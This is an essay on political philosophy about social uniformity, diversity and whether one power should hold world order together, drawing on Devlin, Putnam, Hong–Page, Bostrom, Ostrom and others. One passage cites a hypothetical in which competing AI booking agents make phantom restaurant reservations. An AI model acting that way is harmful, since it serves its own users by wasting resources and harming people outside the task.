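In 1957 a British government committee recommended that the law stop punishing men for consensual homosexual acts in private. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, "The Enforcement of Morals". He argued that shared ideas about how to live hold a society together, and that a society can fall apart from within when its members stop sharing them. He concluded that society may punish immorality for the same reason it punishes treason, even if the act harms nobody directly. Devlin wanted the law to allow as much freedom as was safe for society, but he thought society had reached the limit of what it could tolerate when ordinary people, such as jurors, felt real disgust at a practice.

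H. L. A. Hart agreed that every society needs some shared morality, including rules against violence and fraud. But he saw no evidence that people who break a rule about sex go on to attack or defraud others. He also accused Devlin of sliding from the claim that a society needs some shared morality to the claim that a society is identical with its current morality. On the second view, a society could not change its morality on divorce without becoming a different society.

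Devlin answered that he had never called every departure from shared morals a threat, only said that any departure could become one, as any act of subversion could. That is true, but a state that wants to punish a particular act needs evidence of what that act will lead to, and a juror's disgust is not such evidence. England and Wales adopted the committee's main proposal in 1967, and society there did not collapse. Devlin's argument would also protect any morals a society shared, including a belief that women should obey their brothers.

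### Trust among the like-minded

A milder worry is that differences between people gradually wear down trust. Putnam (2007), in *E Pluribus Unum*, tested a version of this with a survey of about 30,000 Americans, including samples from 41 communities. In Los Angeles and San Francisco, about 30% of people said they trusted their neighbours "a lot", compared with 70–80% in communities in North and South Dakota. People in ethnically diverse places also trusted members of their own ethnic group less, had fewer close friends and gave less to charity. Putnam says they "hunker down". Simple rivalry between groups would not explain the lower trust within groups, because rivalry should make people trust their own group more.

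Much of the gap in trust has other causes, since diverse places also tend to be poorer and have more crime. Putnam controlled for these and many other factors and still found less trust in diverse neighbourhoods. But in his model, even the largest possible difference in diversity changes trust by less than a fifth of a point on a four-point scale, compared with a quarter of a point for owning a home instead of renting.

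Abascal and Baldassarri reanalysed Putnam's data in 2015. According to FORRT's *E Pluribus Unum*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study, they attributed the result to non-white Americans reporting less trust and more often living in diverse places. In *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020) are not fully persuaded, because the reanalysis also controls for the share of white residents, which probably tracks diversity so closely that a statistical model can hardly separate the two.

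Dinesen and his colleagues combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found a partial correlation of −0.0256 between ethnic diversity and trust, with a standard error of 0.0044. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related when other factors are held constant, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most differences in trust are between individuals in the same place, so they estimate that even a perfect relationship between places would reach only about −0.32, and that diversity accounts for less than 1% of the differences in trust between places. The relationship is strongest for trust in neighbours, and nearly three times as strong when researchers measure diversity by neighbourhood instead of by country. Controlling for people's own minority status reduces it by about a third. The effect is probably real but small, and it is hard to be sure of the cause because most of the studies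 compare places at one time.

These studies are also about ethnicity, which Dinesen and colleagues define broadly enough to include language and religion. Ethnic diversity is different from diversity of values, since a village whose families all share the same ancestors can be bitterly divided between communists and monarchists. The political scientist James Q. Wilson came closer to the case for uniformity in his reply to Putnam. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), he argued that people join in community life more readily when their neighbours share their values and beliefs.

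Some of the research Putnam cites supports Wilson. In Himalayan Pakistan, communities with more political, religious and clan diversity were worse at maintaining shared infrastructure. In the American Civil War, Union soldiers deserted more often from companies whose members differed in age, home town and occupation, although nearly all were white men.

But making people more alike would not necessarily make them trust one another. A government that closes a minority's schools may make people more alike but less trusting. People can also come to trust one another while keeping their differences. Among white American soldiers in the Second World War, 62% of those with no contact with black troops opposed mixing black and white platoons in their company, compared with 7% of those who already served in a company with black soldiers. Dinesen and colleagues describe a better-controlled test in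 the Norwegian army, where recruits who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks trusted minorities more afterwards. The recruits shared a task and rules, but not a religion. They also had officers, so it is unclear how far the result would apply to civilian neighbourhoods.

### If one way of life is best

A believer in one true way of life has a simpler argument. If a life of prayer would give everyone a welfare of 10 and any other life would give 7, each person who lives otherwise loses 3, however well they get on with their neighbours. If only a narrow range of futures would be best, a society that lets people choose their own aims will mostly fail to reach it.

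Forcing people to pray may not give them a life worth 10, though. Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing can make a person's life better unless that person endorses it. This seems too strong for children, who may later be glad that somebody made them learn to read, but it is plausible for prayer. A believer could still use persuasion, schooling and social pressure to bring about uniformity without force. The remaining problem is how anyone knows that the life of prayer is the one worth 10.

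### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of life for much the same reason that they should be free to express different opinions. Those who silence an opinion assume that they can't be wrong. They also deprive everyone else of the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is true, or to find out why it is wrong if it is false. Likewise, nobody can tell how good a way of life is until someone has lived it. Mill thought that only a few people would invent practices worth copying, but that life would become a "stagnant pool" without them.

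Hayek added, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle this week, and that no planner could collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he extended the point to freedom in general. Nobody knows in advance who will discover something valuable, so a freedom that only one person in a million uses may benefit the rest more than a freedom everyone uses.

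However, ways of life don't have prices, and their results are harder to judge. The members of a commune may be happy because the commune works or because only cheerful people joined it. Some effects appear only when the founders' children grow up. Hayek also believed long-standing customs can contain knowledge that nobody can put into words, which is a reason to be careful about dropping them. He preferred custom to law partly because a person can break a custom when it seems worth the trouble, and others can then see what happens.

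### Gaus's landscape

Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) turns this doubt about planning against the whole practice of steering by a picture of the perfectly just society. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe each possible society by its institutions, and place similar societies near one another.
2. Give each society a height that represents how just it would be. The result is a landscape.
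3. If each institution contributed to justice separately, the landscape would have a single peak, and a society could reach it by making one improvement after another. But institutions affect how others work, so a change that helps in one setting does harm in another. The landscape therefore has many peaks.
4. People can predict fairly well how a society much like their own would work, but not how a very different one would.
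5. A society will therefore often have to choose between a fairly sure improvement nearby and a move towards a distant ideal that it understands poorly.

Gaus calls this last step "The Choice". *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus 2018) works through an example with four areas of policy, each of which a society can leave to a market, a bureaucracy or a vote, giving 81 possible societies. The table lists five of them as a democratic socialist might arrange and score them.

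| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the ideal | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Further towards it | Vote | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | Uncertain |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

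Voting on public goods brings the society closer to the ideal, but justice falls to 40 because the market still makes some people rich enough to buy influence over the vote. Letting officials set incomes raises justice to 60 but moves the society away from democratic control.

How much this should discourage an idealist depends on the odds of success. Suppose a society that sets out for the ideal either reaches it, scoring 100, or gets stuck at 40. The expected score is higher than the sure 60 only if the chance of success is more than one in three. An idealist can reply that a few bad decades are worth enduring for an ideal that would last for centuries. Gaus answers that the score of 100 is a guess about a society unlike any that people have lived in, and he expects them to revise it drastically as they get closer. That seems right for complete blueprints but less convincing for single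 reforms. People who abolished slavery could know they were moving in the right direction without knowing how every other institution would adapt. Many reforms also both improve things now and bring an ideal closer, so a society doesn't face The Choice at every step.

Variety helps because people with different outlooks disagree about how far a possible society is from the present one. A society that looks remote to a socialist may look like a small change to a religious conservative, so together they notice more options than either would alone. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes a problem, however, which is that people in a uniform society see few alternatives, while people in a diverse one see more but disagree about what they are looking for.

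Separate communities can also try several arrangements at once. North could let officials set incomes while South votes on public goods, and each could observe the other's results. This works better for schools or farming methods than for a currency or an army, which the two communities might have to share.

### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

Gaus adapted a model of problem-solving from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, prove a theorem that many people have used as an argument for diversity. By diversity they mean differences in how people represent and tackle a problem, not differences in ethnicity or gender. Each problem-solver starts from some proposed solution and improves it until they get stuck. The main assumptions are these:

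1. All the solvers rate solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
2. Solvers never make a solution worse.
3. No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
4. Whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it.
5. One solver has the highest average score.

According to the theorem, if solvers are drawn at random from this pool, then with probability one there are some group sizes for which a random group does better than an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

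*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how greater ability can lead to a worse result. Four solutions, A to D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the solution at which each of three solvers stops.

| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B |
| B | B | C | B |
| C | D | C | C |
| D | D | D | D |
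| Average value | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 does best alone, averaging 0.75. Adding a second copy of Solver 1 doesn't raise that average, because both copies get stuck at B. Solvers 2 and 3 each do worse alone, but if they take turns, they get from A to B to C and average 0.81. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem is both faulty and trivial. It fails as stated because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. She argues that the corrected version does little more than restate its assumptions. The theorem relies on an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. Suppose the pool contains six types. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. The fifty best of 10,000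 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top type, who by assumption sometimes fails. An employer choosing among real applicants has no such copies, so the theorem can't guide hiring.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation without this feature. They placed 2,000 points with random heights up to 100 around a circle. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved forward whenever one of those steps led higher. Teams of the ten best solvers averaged a height of 92.56, and random teams of ten averaged 94.53. Thompson reproduced this result but denied that diversity explained it. Teams she picked to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation only illustrated the well-known benefits of randomness in computing.

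Later work mostly rejects that explanation. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses most of Thompson's criticisms but values her point about randomness, while *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the role of diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones. Hong and Page's measure had missed this because it depends on the order of steps. It scores a solver who tries steps of 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one who tries 9, 5 and 6, although both use the same three steps.

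Grim and colleagues also found a limit that matters more for social questions. On a completely random landscape, doing well on one problem gives a solver no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When the researchers made nearby points more similar in height, skill began to carry over between problems, and teams of the best individuals overtook random teams. Random teams won again when solvers could choose from a wider range of steps. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the theorem's proof, but they don't think it can guide a choice between diversity and ability in real cases. They found that nearly half the random teams in the original simulation had all twelve step lengths between them, so those teams could succeed by trying every step length.

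One fairly modest point still holds. As the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson argues in comments on this debate, picking the best individuals does not always produce the best team. People who fail in different places can help one another, and this matters most when a problem is hard and there are many ways to approach it.

The argument applies to social variety only where people agree on what counts as success. If North and South both want fewer infants to die, each can copy whatever works for the other. If North values piety and South values pleasure, they have no common measure of success, and Romaniega is right that the theorem assumes one. So the model supports a variety of methods more than a variety of ultimate values. But people with unusual values often try unusual methods. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and surgeons who treated them developed ways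 of reducing blood loss that now help other patients.

### Common rules, and variety without learning

People can learn from one another's experiments in living only if they share some rules. At the least, they need protection from violence and theft, as Devlin and Hart agreed, and from being forced into someone else's experiment. They also need to be free to report failures. Outsiders will learn little from a sect that punishes members for describing life inside it. Communities that compete for members give people a reason to look at the results, but only if those people can read, travel and leave.

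Some trust is necessary too. Hong and Page's theorem leaves out the difficulties of working together, and they warn that groups of people with different identities often have more conflict and poorer communication. If people respond to variety by withdrawing from one another, they may live beside a better practice for years and never hear of it. A defender of variety therefore has reason to want a common language, some shared schooling or other regular contact, even though each of these makes people a little more alike.

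The value of variety is less clear when nobody learns from it. Suppose North and South live in sealed valleys and will never hear of each other. Variety could still be useful as insurance. If both depend on one crop or one method of government, the same blight or the same kind of tyrant could ruin both. Variety could also suit people better, since people differ. Mill remarked that a man can't get a coat or a pair of shoes to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouseful to choose from. A welfarist can accept both reasons for variety.

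A value pluralist such as Crowder may go further and say that two valleys with different ways of life contain more kinds of good than two similar valleys. But suppose the people of South independently think of North's customs, come to prefer them, and gladly give up their own. Anyone who values variety for its own sake has to count this as a loss, even though it makes everyone in South better off and takes nothing from North. It would be reasonable to regret the change, as people regret the death of a language, but hard to justify making South's children keep up the old customs for the sake of variety that nobody will ever see.

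## Whether one power should hold the order together

Most communities have neighbours who can seize land, pollute a shared river or break an agreement. Two communities with completely different ways of life could still want a common authority to stop them from doing these things to each other. They may also fear what an authority with no rival would do to them both.

### Why people might want a common power

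Hobbes thought nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. He thought people fight for gain, for reputation and out of fear, and that fear can lead even peaceful people to strike first. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People under constant threat won't build or trade much, even on days when nobody fights.

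Promises don't solve this, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In the truce between North and South, each got 3 if both kept it and 1 if both raided, while a lone raider got 4 and its victim 0. Suppose a common power takes 2 from anyone who raids. If the other side keeps the truce, a community now gets 2 by raiding and 3 by keeping it. If the other side raids, it gets −1 by raiding and 0 by keeping the truce. Keeping the truce is therefore better whatever the other side does. Each community then gets 3 instead of 1, so both gain from the common power as long as maintaining it takes less than 2 from each.

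Hobbes argued that people should hand over their power to one man or one assembly, each on condition that the others do the same. He saw less need for this between states. Kings face one another like gladiators with their weapons pointed, he writes, but they protect their subjects' work, so ordinary people don't suffer the misery they would without a ruler. A modern follower of Hobbes could reply that this depended on the weapons of his time, because nuclear missiles can reach the many people behind a frontier who were out of range of cannon.

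### A single decision-maker for the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory.

A singleton need not be a hegemony. It could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic with as much variety as a liberal state has now. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. If all the world's people controlled a singleton on equal terms, no person or minority would rule the rest, although a permanent majority might.

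A singleton's main attraction is that it could end arms races. Suppose North and South each spend a fifth of their income on weapons. They would be just as safe if neither spent anything, but neither dares to stop first. A singleton could forbid the weapons and inspect both sides. Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and stop one state or group from using a technological lead to take almost everything.

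Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to city-states, nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence that the whole world will unite, because many groups merged to defend themselves against a rival, and the whole world would have no outside rival.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more urgent reason for a common power. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep this secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

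The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
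3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
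|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | A few people with unusual motives can each destroy a city | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| A safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| Much worse global warming | Billions of people each do slight harm for a small gain | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the danger | More caution before the first use |

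Improving people's motives would do little about the first kind. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent disaster only if the number needed lay between the old number of willing attackers and the new one. The chance of that is about 6%, close to Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10%.

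Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing. In his extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A global authority might have to make every state take part, since a pathogen from one careless country could kill billions elsewhere. Building such a system would take years, but warning of a threat might come only days or hours ahead, so he discusses building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

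Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he has left most of the arguments against surveillance and world government for others to weigh. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too much on governance.

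One objection to a single power is that a tyranny that watched everyone might never end, whereas humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people, as Europe recovered from the Black Death. A small risk of permanent tyranny could therefore be worse than a larger risk of devastation. This objection is much weaker when the threat is a technology that could kill everyone.

### An authority that nobody can correct

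Kant agreed with Hobbes that independent states live in a condition of war. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that reason requires them to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. But states refuse, so he settles for a league of free states, which he calls a "negative surrogate" for a world republic. The league would have no power over its members, and war might always break out again. Kant hoped it would spread from one powerful republic, because he thought republics were inclined to peace.

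Kant thought even a world of rival states was better than a universal monarchy, in which one power had absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The prediction of collapse is less convincing now. An emperor in 1795 might hear of a distant rebellion weeks after it began, but a government with Bostrom's tags could watch people plan one. Such a despotism might last, which makes Kant's warning more serious.

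A singleton would also have no neighbours to correct it. Bostrom points out that when a state governs badly today, its people may emigrate, copy better ideas from abroad or take courage from freer societies, and other states may overtake it or intervene. Suppose ten equally populous states each have a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny this century. The expected share of the world's people under tyranny is then a tenth, the same as under a single world state with a 10% risk. But if the ten risks are independent, the chance that all ten states become tyrannies is one in ten billion, so there will almost certainly be somewhere to flee to or learn from.

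Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve different societies within itself. This would help correct ordinary mistakes. But these societies would depend on the singleton's permission, just as people depend on Pettit's doorkeeper to let them through. A singleton that turned bad would have a strong reason to withdraw that permission.

Nobody could make a singleton keep its promises. Hobbes accepts this for his own sovereign. He says that subjects authorize everything the sovereign does, so it can't wrong them, and in Part II of *Leviathan* he adds that a sovereign who submits to the civil laws is failing in its duty. But if, as he says, covenants without the sword are only words, then so are a sovereign's promises to its subjects. John Locke objected in 1689 that people would be foolish to protect themselves from foxes by letting lions devour them.

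Many constitutions restrain leaders by dividing power. If a president ignores the courts, the legislature may cut off funds or the army may disobey. A democratic singleton could have similar checks. But checks take time, and an authority that must stop an attack within hours needs someone who can act before a court or legislature meets. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument from vulnerability does not by itself require the authority to be legitimate, so one dominant superpower could provide the protection.

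### When competition wears values away

Without a common authority, competition can push communities to give up things they value. Suppose North and South start with equally large economies. South keeps a weekly day of rest and looks after its old people, and its economy grows by 2% a year. North does neither and grows by 3%. After a century North's economy is about 2.7 times as large as South's, and after five centuries about 130 times. North can then outbid South for anything they both want, or conquer South. South may abandon its day of rest to keep up, even if everyone in both communities would prefer to have one.

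Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a smaller failure of this kind. Competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done its job. So it isn't enough for each AI system in a society to serve its own users faithfully. Trivedi and colleagues add that people will resist or evade an arrangement they stop accepting as legitimate, which is also a problem for an authority imposed by force.

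Competition rewards some of the things people value. Honest traders find partners more easily, and healthy, educated people usually produce more. Competition most threatens things that take a lot of resources and bring no advantage, such as care for the people of East, who are too ill to work. South could stay small and keep its day of rest if nobody could take its land. Secure borders would therefore prevent some of this loss, but someone has to enforce them.

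### Coalitions instead of a ruler

Nora Ammann calls the two dangers *unilateral domination* and *competitive erosion* in "Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing" (2026), which she wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. She worries that steps to avoid one may lead to the other. She proposes building coalitions of people and AI systems that can find and enforce agreements that make some members better off and none worse off.

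Many such agreements never happen because of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding out the facts, working out what one wants, negotiating, and checking that others comply. Suppose North's tanneries earn it 3 but pollute the river, which costs South 5. If South paid North 4 to close them, each side would gain 1. But if negotiating and inspecting cost 3 in total, the deal isn't worth making. Ammann hopes that AI representatives could negotiate cheaply on each person's behalf, and that sensors and secure hardware could show whether people were keeping their agreements. If this reduced the cost to 0.5, the deal would go ahead. The coalition could spend some of its gains on defence and some on benefits for members, which would make it harder to attack and more attractive to join.

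The plan depends first on how many resources defence takes compared with attack. Suppose the coalition produces 100 units a year and its enemies can use 2 to attack it. If stopping one unit of attack takes 10 units of defence, the coalition uses 20 and has 80 left for everything else. If it takes 50, nothing is left. Ammann's best guess is that defence has the advantage, because in a vast universe a powerful actor can usually gain more by expanding elsewhere than by fighting. But that argument is about what self-interested actors will want, not how many resources defence takes, and it doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy a city for its own sake. Ammann thinks that if attack has the advantage, there may be little anyone can do, so people should act as if defence can win. Bostrom would reply that even then people could police themselves far more strictly, and that they might need to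 start early.

Ammann's plan also fails if one actor gains a decisive lead, which she calls the key condition that would defeat such coalitions. She expects no single actor to dominate for at least a few more years, because several AI companies keep overtaking one another and companies that publish their models keep catching up. But she accepts that coming advances could increasingly favour the leader, and she can't rule out a sudden jump. The coalition itself could also gain such a lead. If it became too strong to attack, it might be able to dictate terms to outsiders. If everyone joined, it would resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which he counts as a singleton. Ammann's proposal may therefore be as much a way to build a singleton by agreement as an alternative to one.

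Her third assumption is about unequal shares. Suppose Alice has 2 units of resources and Bob has 1, and both amounts double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but Bob always has what she had a year earlier. Ammann suggests that this may be acceptable if growth continues for long enough. Her argument works well for things like food and medicine, where what matters is mostly how much a person has. It works less well for land by the sea or political influence, because Alice can outbid Bob every year. Hobbes thought that people take pleasure mainly in having more than others, in which case growth will never satisfy Bob.

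The example also works only if both fortunes grow at the same rate. If Bob's grows by 50% a year, he reaches Alice's starting level in 1.7 years but reaches her tenth-year level almost nine years after she does. If growth eventually stops, the gap becomes permanent. East starts with nothing, so it still has nothing after any number of doublings. Agreements that leave nobody worse off also begin from whatever people have now, including what they took or can threaten to take.

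### Commons that their users govern

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence on what people can achieve without a ruler. She studied *common-pool resources* such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is unavailable to others. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of such resources will inevitably ruin them. On a shared pasture, each herder gains by adding another cow, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. Many scholars concluded that a government or a private owner had to take over.

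*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reports field studies in which local users in many parts of the world had devised their own ways to manage shared resources where central authorities had not prevented them. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) notes that other communities fail to prevent overuse. In 1990, Ostrom had proposed eight design principles that seemed to characterise the arrangements that last.

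Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles in two. The table shows the number of cases in which users managed the resource successfully, first with each condition present and then with it absent. The totals vary because many case studies didn't cover every condition.

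| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
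| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation, from small to large | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters that monitors answer to users. At Jylachitti, households paid for two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. The municipality had also banned villagers from gathering even fallen twigs and leaves, which custom had allowed, and few people obeyed the ban.

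These are associations, and in some of them causation may run the other way. A study of 95 forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on what each case study's author considered a success. Even so, the differences are large, and all but the last are statistically significant at the 5% level.

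Hobbes could point out that these communities enforce their own rules by hiring guards and fining offenders. Many also have the backing of a state. Irrigation communities in New Mexico, for example, still share water under court agreements from more than a century ago. Ostrom's evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that a distant ruler must make the rules, but hardly at all against the idea that rules need enforcement.

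### From a village to a world

Cox and colleagues did not test the principles on large systems that no community runs. They think several would plausibly still apply, including proportional benefits, participation and ways to settle disputes. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues write in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that resources that depend on international cooperation, such as shared river basins and large marine ecosystems, are among the hardest to manage.

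Several of the conditions are difficult to meet for the whole world. A village can fine a fisherman or exclude outsiders who overfish, and it may have a court above it. But nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere or easily fine a superpower, and no court can compel all sovereign states.

Climate change is an intermediate case. *The Challenge of Climate Change* argues that cutting emissions now is more urgent than reaching a global agreement, and that such an agreement may not work without national, regional and local efforts. That is a good reason not to wait for an agreement. But suppose that one of 100 equal countries could spend 1 unit to prevent 5 units of damage, spread evenly among them. That country would get back only 0.05 units. Some countries will act anyway, for cleaner air or out of conscience, but others will rely on those efforts unless somebody can make them contribute.

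Ostrom's principles fit least well where one violation could be catastrophic. A mild penalty for a first offence makes sense when a herder grazes one cow too many, because the grass grows back, but not when someone releases a deadly pathogen. Bostrom may be right that only prevention is adequate for such dangers, but his argument supports a narrower authority than a full world government. That authority needs to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It could leave everything else to smaller bodies, much as Ostrom's layered systems do.

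Such an authority would be easier to confine to some narrow tasks than to others. States could send their own observers with inspectors who visit missile sites and a few hundred laboratories, as the households of Jylachitti supervised their guards. But if anyone could make the weapon in a kitchen, the inspectors would have to watch every kitchen, including those of the judges, journalists and legislators who were supposed to supervise them.

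## How people trade the three aims in experiments

Even a narrow authority depends on people mostly following its rules when nobody is watching. Hayek feared that human instincts are poorly suited to the rules of a large free society. For most of human history, people lived in small bands that hunted together and shared the meat, and he thought human feelings of solidarity date from that time. A market connects millions of strangers through abstract rules about property and contract, and under those rules a needy neighbour often ends up with less than a lucky stranger. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argued that people who applied the ethics of the band to the whole society would destroy it. He regarded the demand for social justice as an instinct inherited from life in those bands.

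Gaus (2015), in *The Egalitarian Species*, draws on studies of foragers to give a different account of those instincts. Foragers valued their independence, resisted bullies and kept shirkers under control. They shared meat partly as insurance against an unlucky hunt. Gaus (2021), in *The Rise of a Normative Species*, agrees with Hayek that the core of human morality arose among hunter-gatherers, but thinks Hayek largely overlooked *strong reciprocity*, the willingness to cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Norms against bullying and domination are impartial, so people can extend them to strangers. Hayek also accepted "an assured minimal income" for everyone, which narrows his disagreement with Gaus about poverty.

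If Hayek is right about our instincts, people who divide money between strangers would tend to share it equally, whatever rule produced the inequality. Gaus's view implies that they would instead care about how the inequality arose and treat free riders harshly.

### Choosing a principle before knowing one's income

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) built a rough version of Rawls's original position. They put students in groups of five at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students learned about several principles for distributing income, took a test on them, and discussed, usually for about 25 minutes, which one their group should adopt. Most groups had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. In most of the experiments, each student then drew an income at random from a distribution that fitted the group's principle, and received a small payment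 based on that income. In others, income depended on a task the students knew nothing about when they chose the principle.

Suppose a society can have one of three income distributions. The lowest income is $6,000 in A, with an average of $30,000; $12,000 in B, with an average of $27,000; and $14,000 in C, with an average of $18,000. The table shows which distribution ranks highest under each principle, and how many of the 81 groups that chose a principle chose that one.

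| Principle | Selects | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, with a guaranteed floor of (say) $10,000 | B | 63 |
| Highest average | A | 10 |
| Highest average, with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | Depends on the limit | 7 |
| Highest possible floor (Rawls's difference principle) | C | 1 |

Another seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree. The experimenters there asked for a vote after five minutes instead of letting students talk for as long as they liked.

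Students who favoured an income floor said that nobody should starve, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work. One wanted to be rich without having to feel that others were hungry. The researchers varied the experiment by lowering the lowest incomes and raising the highest, by giving students $40 and then taking some of it back, and by removing every mention of justice from the instructions. Across these versions, about three-quarters of the groups chose a floor.

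A group that agrees on a floor must still decide how high it should be. In the example, a floor of $5,000 would allow A, and a floor of $13,000 would require C. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw. So people who want a floor can still disagree about nearly everything that divides Rawls from someone who wants the highest average.

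The experiment is also a weak test of Rawls's argument about intolerable outcomes, because these students risked only a few dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that they could not turn such sums into lifetime incomes. The result does not refute Harsanyi either. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat the highest average income as his principle, but he wanted the highest average *utility*. If an extra thousand dollars helps a poor person much more than a rich one, his followers might also choose B.

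### Luck, merit and the cost of equality

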